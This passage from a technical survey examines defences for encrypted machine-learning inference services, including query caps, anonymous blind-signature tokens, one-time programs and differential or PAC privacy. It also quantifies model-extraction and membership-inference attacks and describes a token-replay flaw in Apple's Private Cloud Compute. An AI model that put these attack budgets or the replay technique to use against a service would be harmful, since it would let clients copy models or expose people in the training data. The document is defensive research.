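The theorem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues applies only when the right label is more likely than the wrong one on every input, so a defence can escape it by concentrating its errors on a few inputs. *Model Privacy* (2025), which develops a general theory of such attacks and defences, also argues that noise must be structured to fit the queries if it is to be effective.

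In 2014, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a defence that needs no access to the query. The server trains a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for every query. The classifiers agree on clear cases and differ near the boundary, where an attacker wants precise answers. On 15 datasets, the attacker's copies typically had about ten times the error of copies made from a fixed model, and honest clients saw no notable loss of accuracy.

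Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that the best algorithms for choosing queries failed against this defence, but a simpler algorithm, which does not adapt its queries to earlier answers, still recovered the model. Kanpak and colleagues consider the defence compatible with HE-OFT but have not measured how much it would reduce accuracy. It is the most promising form of noise here and makes the model harder to copy, though a client who keeps querying can still succeed.

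A server can also make a permanent change to the model. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) mainly protects clients from dishonest servers by mixing test inputs whose answers are known into each batch of queries. To discourage copying, it also alters the network's activation layer to return misleading probabilities. Because this change is part of the model, the server can apply it without reading the input. It adds less than 1 per cent to the running time and communication, and it reduced a copy's accuracy by up to 42.7 per cent and the model's own accuracy by 1.75 per cent.

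Because the defence reduces the model's accuracy only slightly, most of its labels must still be right, and a client can discard the misleading probabilities and train on the labels alone. The defence can therefore protect the model little better than returning only labels would, although it avoids the computationally demanding argmax. An attacker who learns the altered probabilities accurately would also have a model almost as good as the one that honest clients pay for.

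### Checks under encryption and proofs from the client

Kanpak and colleagues write that each of the four usual defences would need the server to decrypt the query. This is true if the server has to know the outcome. But a server can also compute a check under encryption and use the result without seeing it. For instance, it could compute an encrypted flag *b* that is 1 for a normal input and 0 for an unusual one, and return

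$$b \cdot y_{\text{true}} + (1-b)\cdot y_{\text{false}}.$$

This implements adaptive misinformation without decrypting the queries. It is consistent with Proposition 1 because the server performs the same operations on every ciphertext and never learns *b*.

The flag requires at least one encrypted comparison. In HE-OFT, each round of the tournament takes about 200 seconds on one core, so a separate threshold test would add roughly as much time to every query. Measuring how unusual the input is would take further computation. Monitoring a client over time would be harder still, because the server would have to keep every earlier query, at 7.5 MiB each, and compare each new one with all of them. The 12,000 queries that are enough to copy the four-class head would take up about 88 GiB.

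Hidden decisions also create a risk for honest clients. If a rare condition makes a patient's record unusual, the service would return a false diagnosis without the hospital or the company noticing. The company could instead arrange for someone to decrypt the flag, and refuse suspicious queries openly. But decrypting the flag reveals something about every honest record, so the security definition would have to list it as a leak. An attacker could also learn from the refusals which invented records pass.

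The client could also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about its query without revealing it. Proving that the features in an HE-OFT query lie in the permitted range would not stop copying, because an attacker can easily invent features within that range. A stronger proof would show that the client computed the features by running the public part of the model on some text. The client would then have to prove a complete run of a large neural network for every query, and an attacker could still make up the text.

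A laboratory or another trusted institution would have to sign each record to establish that it describes a real patient. The hospital could then prove that its encrypted query contains a signed record without showing which one. This would prevent clients from querying arbitrary points, but every data source would have to join the signing system. A hospital with thousands of genuine, varied records could still train a copy of the model on the answers. Kanpak and colleagues point out that an honest client whose inputs vary widely already comes close to their attack, so even a service that checked every record perfectly would need to limit the number of answers separately.

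## Can a cap on queries supply the missing guarantee?

A server can count encrypted queries without reading them. Counting takes almost no extra computation and, unlike adding random errors to the answers, doesn't make them less accurate. A limit on the number of answers therefore suits an encrypted service better than any other control.

A limit also changes the security definition. Without one, the simulator needs a list of answers that can grow as long as the client keeps querying. In HE-OFT's definition, the trusted party keeps a counter for each client, so the list has at most *Q* entries per client, where the model's owners choose *Q*. The proof guarantees that a client gets at most *Q* answers, but not that *Q* answers are too few to copy the model.

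### Setting the allowance

In the version of HE-OFT that Kanpak and colleagues tested, all ten organisations must take part in every decryption. Ten colluding organisations could simply decrypt the head, so the largest coalition worth defending against has nine members. They can pool 9*Q* answers. On the four-class news task AG-News, a copy with a fidelity of 0.90 takes about 12,000 labels, so preventing it requires

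$$9Q < 12{,}000, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad Q < 1{,}333.$$

Kanpak and colleagues put the limit at about 1,300 queries per organisation. The limit is about 22,000 for Banking77, a 77-class task where reaching the same fidelity takes 200,000 labels. Small models need the tightest caps because they have the fewest parameters to recover.

An honest hospital that sent 50 records a day would use up an allowance of 1,300 answers in 26 days. The owners would then have to turn the hospital away, raise the allowance or train a new head. A new head trained on much the same records would probably give mostly the same labels, so an attacker could still use the answers it had collected from the old one.

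The right cap depends on how faithful a copy the owners want to prevent. At the measured number of labels per parameter, they can allow each organisation only about 500 queries if they want to prevent even a copy with a fidelity of 0.80 on AG-News, but about 3,400 if they object only to copies above 0.95.

These figures are all for an attacker who fits a linear model to the labels. An attacker who instead solved for the boundaries of the AG-News head would need to locate 2,304 points. With 11,700 answers, nine organisations could use about five queries per point, enough to locate each one within 1/32 of the search interval. Kanpak and colleagues did not test how faithful a copy made from such rough points would be. The cap does rule out guaranteed exact recovery by any attack, because that requires at least 18,432 labels, more than the nine organisations can get.

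The cap protects the people in the training data even less. An organisation with 1,300 queries could use OSLO, an attack that needs one query per person, to test whether each of 1,300 people was in the training data. Lowering *Q* enough to prevent this would leave honest clients with no queries. In HE-OFT, these people's protection depends on how little the head reveals about them, which is the same at every *Q*.

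Commercial services usually limit how fast a client can send queries or how much it can spend. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, Anthropic's first paid tier allows 50 requests a minute, and OpenAI's highest tier lets a client spend up to $200,000 a month. At 50 requests a minute, a client could collect 12,000 labels in four hours. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that $8,000 would buy enough queries to recover one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rate and spending limits prevent overload and unexpected bills, but a cap meant to prevent copying has to count every answer for as long as the model is in use.

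### Who counts, and who is counted

The server is the obvious place to count queries, since it receives all of them. A company that hosts its own model also has good reason to count correctly. In HE-OFT, however, the organisations own the model and someone else may run the server, and that operator could ignore the cap to help one of the organisations. This possibility does not contradict Kanpak and colleagues' theorem about dishonest clients, which already assumes an honest server, but that assumption must now include honest counting.

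The organisations can count queries themselves, because those that help decrypt an answer see who asked for it. This works if all of them take part every time. If any four of the ten can decrypt, however, a client could send 1,300 queries with the help of each of three separate groups of three organisations. Each group would see a client within its allowance, but the client would have 3,900 answers. Kanpak and colleagues therefore recommend either requiring every organisation to take part in decryption or setting up a separate service that the organisations trust only to count.

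Even if a service counts each client's queries correctly, a cap per client does not limit what one person can collect by posing as several clients. That is hard to do in HE-OFT, where the clients are known organisations that each hold a share of the key. In a public service, a person can open many accounts or use other people's. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a cap of 1,300 per account would not have stopped a typical account.

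Clients can also sell the labels they receive. If all ten organisations in HE-OFT each sold 1,300 labels to the same outsider, the outsider would have 13,000, more than the 12,000 needed for a good copy, without anyone helping to decrypt the head. The nine-member calculation does not cover this case. Cryptography cannot stop a client from passing on a label it has read, and many clients have to do so, as when a hospital tells a patient the diagnosis.

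A cap on the total number of answers given to all clients would remain effective despite false accounts, collusion and resale. Ten organisations sharing 12,000 answers would get 1,200 each, only slightly fewer than under the separate caps. But a public service with a million users could not operate with only 12,000 answers.

### Counting clients without identifying them

A server normally has to identify its clients to count each one's queries. Anonymous tokens let it enforce a cap without recording who asked and how often.

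One common method uses *blind signatures*, which let a server sign a number it cannot see. In an example with very small numbers, the server publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 33, so only the remainder after division by 33 counts.

1. **Blind issue.** The client chooses a token, 5, and a blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 from its named account. The server checks that the account has some allowance left, deducts one, and signs by raising 7 to its secret power: 7<sup>7</sup> leaves 28. The client divides by its blinding number and gets 14, which is the server's signature on 5.
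2. **Spending.** The client sends its encrypted query with the token 5 and the signature 14, over a connection that hides its identity. The server checks that 14<sup>3</sup> leaves 5.
3. **Detecting double spending.** The server looks for 5 in its list of spent tokens. If it is missing, the server adds it and answers the query. Otherwise it refuses.

The server saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and 5 and 14 when the client spent it. It cannot match the two pairs, because for any valid token there is a blinding number that would have turned the token's first number into 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so clients cannot sign tokens themselves.

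An earlier IETF draft standard, *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), applies the cap when the server issues tokens, by limiting how many a client can get for each service in a fixed period. Each token works only once, as the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026) notes, so a client allowed 1,300 queries needs 1,300 tokens.

Newer designs put the whole allowance into one credential. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a token holds a balance. To spend part of it, the client reveals the token's serial number and proves in zero knowledge that the balance is large enough. The server records the serial number and signs a new token for the remainder, without learning the balance or the new token's serial number.

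Another approach, *k-times anonymous authentication*, has the client compute a pseudorandom value from its secret key, the current period and a counter. The client proves that it is registered and that the counter is below the limit. If it reuses a counter value, it produces the same pseudorandom value, which the server recognises. The server needs some time to check these proofs. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks into a hardware enclave, which makes them about 28 times faster than in two earlier schemes but makes anonymity depend on the chip. HE-OFT would gain little from the extra speed, because one of its queries takes minutes anyway. It would also need a period as long as the model's life, because the allowance resets each period.

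A server can also punish double spending. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that users of language models deposit money once and then send anonymous requests, each with a numbered ticket. With each request the client sends a point (*x*, *y*) on a secret line,

$$y = k + a x,$$

where *k* is the client's secret key, *a* depends on the key and the ticket, and *x* depends on the request. A single point does not reveal the key. If the client uses the ticket for two different requests, the server has two points and can draw the line. With the points (2, 13) and (5, 22), for instance, the slope is 3 and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Whoever has the key can claim the deposit. The proposal limits a client to what it has paid for, so a client with enough money could still buy the answers it needs for a copy.

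The proposal also includes a second deposit. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can destroy this deposit but cannot keep it. A server that could not read the requests could not tell whether one broke the rules, so it would have no grounds for destroying the deposit.

In a reply to Crapis and Buterin, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that a provider could link anonymous requests by the length and timing of the responses. The engineer suggested selling responses in a few fixed sizes, which would add about 20 to 40 per cent to the cost. Homomorphic encryption avoids part of this problem because the server performs the same operations whatever the query contains.

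### Anonymous tokens in use

Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers decrypt each request inside locked-down hardware instead of computing on ciphertexts. One requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that an attacker should not be able to target a particular user's data, so the system has to count requests without identifying the sender.

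A device proves that it is eligible and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this token for batches of one-time tokens through a relay that hides its internet address. Each request uses one of these one-time tokens. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Private to Tell* that a device keeps about 50 of them in reserve. Once a user has used up the daily quota, the service issues no more until about the next day.

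The deployed system did not fully enforce these rules. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when used tokens were put back on a device, the service accepted the same token two to five times. If a service with an allowance of 1,300 queries accepted each token five times, a client could get 6,500 answers. The service also accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have caught at least some of these swaps.

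Zhou and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this by copying tokens from a victim's Mac. An attacker who had used up their own quota regained access immediately, and the service counted the requests against the victim's quota. Apple fixed the vulnerability in macOS 26.2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a token has to be cryptographically bound to its rightful user, because otherwise anyone who holds it can use it.

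Some designers want tokens to be transferable. Schlesinger and Katz explain how a client can spend zero credits to get a fresh token and give it to someone else. Transferable tokens are convenient for prepaid credit but don't help prevent copying, since an attacker can buy other people's allowances. Binding tokens to devices makes this harder, though a device's owner can still submit queries for the attacker and pass on the answers.

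Anonymous tokens do not stop one person from opening several accounts either. Akama and colleagues assume that identity checks at registration prevent this, so the client has to identify itself once, and only its later queries are anonymous.

### Restricting the type of query

Allen and colleagues propose limiting the type of query as well as the number. In their example, a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications. The applicant logs in to the websites that hold their financial records, and a system called an *oracle* passes the records on with proof of where they came from. The websites need no changes, so the bank does not have to persuade every institution to sign its records. A hardware enclave or another protected system then runs the model on the authenticated records and reveals only the decision.

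An attacker could then no longer submit arbitrary numbers. The records also help establish who the applicant is. The service can use this to counter false accounts by enforcing one allowance per person, without learning the person's name.

How much harder this makes copying is unknown. Allen and colleagues give no measurements, and they list as an open problem how to measure the protection authenticated sources offer against misleading inputs, a related threat. Clients often have some control over genuine records, for example by moving money between their own accounts and requesting a new statement. Oracles can also let users share only part of a record. If a service accepted any selection of fields from a 20-field record, one record would yield about a million different queries.

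Many services take inputs that no trusted source holds, because users create them on the spot. Examples include a customer's question to a bank, as in Banking77, most requests to a language model, and a photograph the user has just taken. A certified camera could sign the photograph, but an attacker could point the camera at a screen. Authenticated inputs therefore suit decisions based on official records, such as those on loans or insurance claims, much better than they suit general-purpose models.

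### A limit that needs no server

In theory, an owner can enforce a cap without anyone keeping count. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced *one-time programs*, which run on a single input of the user's choice and then become useless. Software alone cannot enforce this limit, because a user can copy a program and run each copy on a different input.

The construction combines a garbled circuit with a simple hardware device called a *one-time memory*. The owner garbles the model, which produces two codes for every bit of the input, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner stores each pair in its own one-time memory. When the user asks for one code, the device releases it and destroys the other. With one code per bit, the user can run the circuit on exactly one input.

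An allowance of *Q* answers requires *Q* garbled circuits, each with its own one-time memories. A query to HE-OFT's head has 768 features. At 16 bits per feature, each query needs 12,288 one-time memories, and an allowance of 1,300 needs about 16 million. Because the user physically holds the memories, they must also resist attempts to read the second code before the device destroys it.

A counter inside an ordinary enclave would need far fewer resources, but Allen and colleagues warn that whoever operates an enclave may be able to interrupt it and restore an earlier state. A client that ran the model on its own machine could reset the counter this way and start again. Systems such as ROTE prevent this by having enclaves on several machines keep track of one another's counters, so the client's machine has to stay in contact with others. One-time memories don't require that contact, but clients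 can still pool the answers they receive.

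## Can differential privacy give a guarantee that survives unlimited queries?

A cap on queries does little to protect the people in the training data, because a membership attack may need only one answer per person. Differential privacy can protect them however many answers a client collects, if the model's owner adds the noise during training. If the owner instead trains an ordinary model and randomises its answers, each answer weakens the protection a little. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this, but both assume that the server can read the queries.

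### Noise during training

The usual method of private training is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Ordinary training goes through the data in batches. For each example, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's weights to fit that example better, and then adjusts the weights using the batch's average gradient. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the effect of a single example, and then adds random noise to the average.

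Every training step uses up some of the total ε, often called the *privacy budget*. But the trainer decides how many steps to run, and clients cannot add more. Once training ends, the *post-processing* rule applies: nothing anyone computes from a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee.

The proof takes two lines. Let *M(D)* be the model trained on the records *D*, and let *g* stand for everything that happens afterwards, including the client's choice of queries and the model's answers. For any set *S* of possible conversations, let *T* be the set of models that lead to a conversation in *S*. Then

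$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T]$$
$$\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

If a model is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee for its training records does not depend on the number of queries. It holds even if the client adapts each query to all the earlier answers and has unlimited computing power. The answers, and any copy of the model that a client extracts from them, are post-processing of the trained model, so they expose the training records no more than the model itself does.

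Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, convert ε and δ into a limit on membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right with probability at most

$$1 - \frac{1-\delta}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With a tiny δ, an attacker who starts from even odds can guess whether a record was in the training data with an accuracy of at most about 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, 73.1 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent at ε = 8. Real attacks on models with a large ε are usually much less accurate than this limit, but the evidence for that extra protection comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

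### What private training costs

The noise makes models less accurate. Zhu and colleagues report that the best private training from scratch reaches 72.3 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 1, while an ordinary network in their experiments reached 97.4 per cent. On CIFAR-100, private training reaches 43.3 per cent, even at ε = 3, compared with 84.0 per cent for the ordinary network. Training first on public images raises private accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.7 per cent at ε = 1, but the guarantee then covers only the private images.

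Language models show a similar gap. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy throughout at ε = 2. The model correctly answered 11 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40 per cent for Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 52 per cent against Gemma 3's 71. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, which may explain part of the difference. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

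In return, VaultGemma appears to have memorised very little. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model repeated some of its training text.

VaultGemma's ε applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a document or a person. The training data could contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By the standard rule for groups of records, ε for a document that fills seven sequences could be as high as 14, seven times the value for one sequence, which guarantees almost no protection. An owner who wants to protect patients therefore has to define a record as everything one patient contributed.

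A larger model does not necessarily make up for the lost accuracy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the total noise grows with model size. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best model for a given amount of computing power is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Extra computing power sometimes barely helped unless the trainer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

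The noise particularly affects rare facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen before. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics, and measured what share of its claims the originals supported. For 124 articles on recent AI products and related topics, the results were:

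| Training on the new articles | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9 per cent |
| Ordinary | 37.7 per cent |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 per cent |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 per cent |

At ε = 8, the model seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics. It made false claims in place of the facts it had missed. In a further experiment, a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that reliably learned a fact from one record would reveal that the record was in its training data.

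### What private training leaves exposed

Differential privacy covers only what depends on an individual record, so it does not stop a client from copying the model.

Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the whole population. If 70 per cent of a hospital's patients are women, removing one patient hardly changes that share, so a differentially private model may reveal it. The property-inference attacks of Huang and colleagues recover this kind of fact. A model may also reveal that people in a certain occupation often develop a certain disease, and an employer could use that to draw conclusions about someone whose record was never in the data.

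Many owners apply DP-SGD only when they adapt an existing model to their own records. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected, because the model may already have memorised parts of it.

### Noise in the answers

Private training protects records even from an attacker who sees every weight, but clients of an encrypted service see only answers. Most answers would be the same with or without any particular record, so adding noise to millions of weights may seem unnecessary. In 2018, Dwork and Feldman proposed private prediction, which randomises the answers instead.

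The difficulty is that every answer now uses up some of the budget. Suppose each answer satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε<sub>0</sub> and no δ of its own. *Basic composition* says that *k* answers together satisfy it with

$$\varepsilon = k\,\varepsilon_0.$$

*Advanced composition* gives a better bound in return for a small δ:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\,\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1).$$

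It is better because some answers make a record seem more likely to have been in the data and others make it seem less likely, so the evidence tends to grow with the square root of *k*.

For example, suppose a service gives a million answers with a total ε of 1 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>. Basic composition allows an ε<sub>0</sub> of only 0.000001 per answer. Under advanced composition, the square root is about 4,800, so ε<sub>0</sub> can be roughly 0.0002, or 200 times as much. Even with that ε<sub>0</sub>, a service that protected yes-or-no answers by sometimes flipping them could return the model's answer only 50.005 per cent of the time.

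A service can do better by splitting the training records into separate groups, training a model on each, and returning the result of a noisy vote. One record can then change only one vote. But at ε<sub>0</sub> = 0.0002, the standard (Laplace) noise has a scale of 5,000 votes. Even if the models always agreed, the service would need about 39,000 of them, each with its own training data, to keep the noise from changing more than 1 per cent of its yes-or-no answers.

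*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) notes that, under standard composition, the amount of training data needed grows with the square root of the number of queries. Doubling the data therefore allows four times as many queries, but no finite amount allows an unlimited number. The paper presents a method whose data requirement grows much more slowly. When Zhu and colleagues tested a standard voting system with a fixed total privacy budget, its accuracy fell towards random guessing as the number of queries grew.

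The count must also include the answers given to all clients, since each answer may reveal something about the same training records and clients can combine the answers they receive. A total of one million answers, split equally among a thousand hospitals, gives each hospital 1,000.

An owner can stop using up the privacy budget by producing a fixed set of differentially private outputs and using only those from then on. In *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models*, Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues (2025) have a language model write artificial examples based on private records, which uses some of the budget for every token. They then put these examples in the prompts of a language model that answers queries. By the post-processing rule, that model can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss for the records.

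### A predictor that never has to stop

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a service can answer queries forever without first producing a differentially private model. It proves that a service whose answers depend only on the original training set gains nothing by keeping its model hidden.

If the service always uses the same model, an attacker can query every possible input and record the answers. The complete list is a model, and it is differentially private because the answers were. So anyone who can build such a service can build a private model from the same number of records. If the service changes its model over time, the attacker can query random inputs until every input has come up, then keep one randomly chosen answer for each. The resulting model is still nearly as accurate as the service.

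All the known lower bounds on private learning therefore apply to such a service, and some are severe. Suppose a test result above some unknown threshold indicates a disease. An ordinary learner can find an accurate threshold from a fixed number of patients, however finely the test measures, but a private learner needs more patients as the number of possible results increases. The number needed grows extremely slowly but without limit, so learning the threshold privately is impossible if the result can be any real number.

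Naor and colleagues avoid these bounds by letting the service learn from its queries. The amount of data it needs depends on the *VC dimension* of a class of functions, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

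The service works in rounds:

1. It splits its labelled records into groups whose size is proportional to the VC dimension, and trains an ordinary classifier on each group.
2. It answers each query with a noisy vote among the classifiers. A clear majority uses almost none of the budget, because no single record could have changed the outcome. The service shuts down if too many votes are close.
3. At the end of the round, it relabels the queries with one function from the class, using a private procedure. The relabelled queries replace the old records as the training set for the next round.

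If we ignore constants, *n* records and a VC dimension of *v* give *n*/*v* classifiers, which can answer about (*n*/*v*)<sup>2</sup> queries. With *v* = 10 and 1,000 records, the service has 100 classifiers and can answer 10,000 queries. Those queries become the next training set, which supports a million queries in the following round. With 50 records, the service could answer only 25 queries, leaving less data for the next round. The original training set must therefore be larger than about *v*<sup>2</sup>, but it need not grow with the number of queries. The service also halves its error target in every round so that mistakes do not build up.

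Since later answers depend on earlier queries, the guarantee has to cover the queries as well. A client can learn very little about any one hospital's query, even if it chooses most of the other queries and sees all their answers.

The construction is far from practical. The formula for the training set's size contains a constant above 10<sup>10</sup>, so even learning a threshold would take more than ten billion records. The relabelling step runs in polynomial time for thresholds and some other classes, but not for all. The answers are accurate only if the queries come from the same distribution as the training data, but the privacy guarantee holds even if a client chooses its queries maliciously.

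*Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) addressed some of these problems. In the original version, a few strange queries could spoil the training set for all later users. Stemmer showed that the service can stay accurate on genuine queries even if they make up only a fraction γ of the total, but it needs about 1/(αγ) times as much data, where α is the permitted error rate. With an error rate of 10 per cent and half the queries genuine, that is 20 times as much.

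Stemmer also dealt with δ. The definition of differential privacy permits a full leak of about a fraction δ of the queries, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of queries. The original training set therefore still had to grow with the number of queries, though slowly. A slightly weaker definition of privacy removes this dependence. For some simple classes, such as rectangles in many dimensions, Stemmer found efficient algorithms that need an amount of data that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

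*Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* (Sanyal, 2026) proves that a private predictor that receives the correct label after each prediction can keep its expected number of mistakes below a fixed limit, however long it runs. By contrast, a private learner that publishes its model at every step makes more and more mistakes if δ shrinks as the sequence of examples grows. But Sanyal's theorem covers only sequences fixed in advance, so it does not apply to a client that adapts its queries.

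In an encrypted service, the server cannot read the queries, so it cannot simply train on them. Naor and colleagues mention that the service could instead learn from fresh unlabelled records. A hospital could supply the records of patients who agree to this, and the server would never need to see a client's query. The server would still have to count the close votes, and that count depends on the query. It could compute the count under encryption, but decrypting the result would reveal a little about the client's record.

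### Noise that depends on disagreement

Zhu and colleagues instead use *PAC privacy* (probably approximately correct privacy), which sets the noise according to how much the answers vary when the training data change. Differential privacy requires enough noise for the worst possible dataset, even if the answer to a query would almost never change in practice.

To prepare, the owner draws 128 random subsets of the available records so that every record is in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. The owner then secretly picks one of the 128 as the real model. When a query arrives, all 128 models classify it. If they agree, the answer reveals nothing about which model is real, and the service returns it without noise. If they disagree, the service adds noise to the real model's vote before choosing the label.

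An attacker with unlimited adaptive queries may, after a few answers, consider some subsets more likely than others and choose the next query to exploit this. The service therefore calculates the probabilities an ideal attacker would assign to the subsets, updates them after every answer, and adjusts the noise in the next answer to match. Zhu and colleagues call this adaptive noise calibration. Earlier methods either added as much noise as differential privacy would, or had a leakage bound that grew with the square of the number of queries.

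With adaptive calibration, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of queries. Leakage here means mutual information, the average amount that the answers reveal about which subset is real. If each answer leaks at most *b*, then *T* answers leak at most *bT*, and an attacker who starts with even odds can infer a person's membership with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}.$$

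For *b* = 2<sup>−32</sup> and a million answers, the limit is 51.08 per cent. The owner could give about 477 million answers before it reached 73.1 per cent, which corresponds to ε = 1. The budget is still finite, but few services would ever use it up.

On CIFAR-10, the service was 87.79 per cent accurate at this setting, well above the 72.3 per cent for private training at ε = 1. The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks:

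| Task | Trained on all records | Trained on one subset, no noise | With noise, *b* = 2<sup>−32</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 87.4 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.4 | 95.8 | 87.8 |
| News topics (AG-News) | 91.6 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.1 | 85.1 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 84.0 | 77.8 | 56.1 |

Only queries on which the models disagree get noise, but that noise is very large. Suppose 127 models choose one label and one chooses another. According to the noise formula, at *b* = 2<sup>−32</sup> the first answer to such a query needs noise about 4,000 times as large as the difference between the two votes, so the service effectively picks one of the two labels at random. A diagnosis would therefore be reliable for a patient with a typical record but might be random for one with an unusual record.

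PAC privacy also assumes much more than differential privacy does. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, even if the attacker knows all the records but one. PAC privacy assumes that the owner chose the training data at random and that the attacker has no other information about the choice. It also hides only which records the owner used from the available pool, and assumes the attacker knows the whole pool. If a cancer clinic puts all its patients in the pool, the sensitive fact is that someone is in the pool, and the 51.08 per cent figure does not cover that. The method is therefore best suited to cases where being in the pool is harmless.

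Zhu and colleagues also used the private answers to train a model that can take unlimited queries. They had the service label 210,000 public images and kept only the labels that the noise was very unlikely to have changed, about 40 per cent. The new model trained on these images was 91.86 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, better than the service itself. However many queries clients send it, the limit on membership inference stays at 50.49 per cent, because nothing computed from the 210,000 answers can leak more than the answers did. The approach requires a large supply of suitable public images, and the researchers tested it only on CIFAR-10 because they knew of no similar supply for the other tasks.

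### Private text, one token at a time

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to language models in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (September 2026). They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to 128 overlapping subsets of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, the original public model proposed 200 candidates and the 128 adapted models voted among them. The vote was unanimous about 83 per cent of the time, so most tokens needed no noise.

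The system kept 74 per cent of the improvement in next-token accuracy that ordinary training on the articles would have brought. Most of the shortfall came from training on only half the articles. The limit on membership inference was again 51.08 per cent, but after a million tokens instead of a million answers, which is only 2,000 answers at 500 tokens each.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with PMixED, which satisfies differential privacy by moving the adapted models' predictions towards those of a public model. They set both systems to the same limit on membership inference. Over 100 tokens, PMixED kept at most 56 per cent of its possible improvement, and over a million tokens it kept at most 3 per cent. Their system kept 98 per cent throughout. But PMixED's guarantee is stronger because it does not depend on a random choice of training data.

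The PAC method does not stop a model from repeating its training text. In one test, the researchers set the 64 models that had trained on a certain phrase to reproduce it perfectly. The service then produced the phrase about half the time, whether or not the real model was one of the 64. An attacker could read the phrase but could not tell whether the real model had trained on it.

### Who adds the noise in an encrypted service?

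Private training is easy to combine with encryption because the owner can train with DP-SGD and then serve the model like any other. The noise added during training does not slow queries. The people in the training data have to trust whoever trained the model, because the finished weights do not show whether they added the right amount of noise.

With private prediction, the owner can add noise to an encrypted score without decrypting it. If the service returns labels, the owner must add the noise before the server selects the highest score. The client must not know the noise, since the client could then subtract it, but the owner may know it because the owner already has the training records.

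In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), SAFHIRE's designers suggest adding noise in this way, but they calculate the noise from differences between inputs. To protect training records, the owner would have to calculate it from how much one record can change an answer.

Voting systems would be very slow under encryption. HE-OFT takes 443 seconds on one processor core to compute an encrypted label, so 128 labels would take almost 16 hours. For every query, a PAC-private service would also have to measure the disagreement among the votes and update its probabilities without seeing them.

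When several organisations train or serve a model together, the privacy guarantee depends on who adds the noise. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) considers a server that adds noise to a jointly trained model before releasing it. If the server colludes with all but one of the organisations, they can subtract the noise and recover the remaining organisation's contribution exactly.

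The organisations can avoid this by each encrypting some noise, which the server then adds together. *Improving Utility of Differentially Private Mechanisms through Cryptography-based Technologies* (2020) describes a scheme in which the shares add up to exactly the noise that differential privacy requires, so nobody knows the total noise. But dishonest organisations can still subtract their own shares. If nine out of ten do so, the remaining noise has only about a third of the intended standard deviation.

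A dishonest organisation can also submit an encrypted zero, which the server cannot distinguish from real noise. The safest arrangement is for every organisation to add the full amount of noise itself. Each then has to rely only on its own noise and on the server including it, but when all ten are honest, the result has about three times as much noise as it needs.

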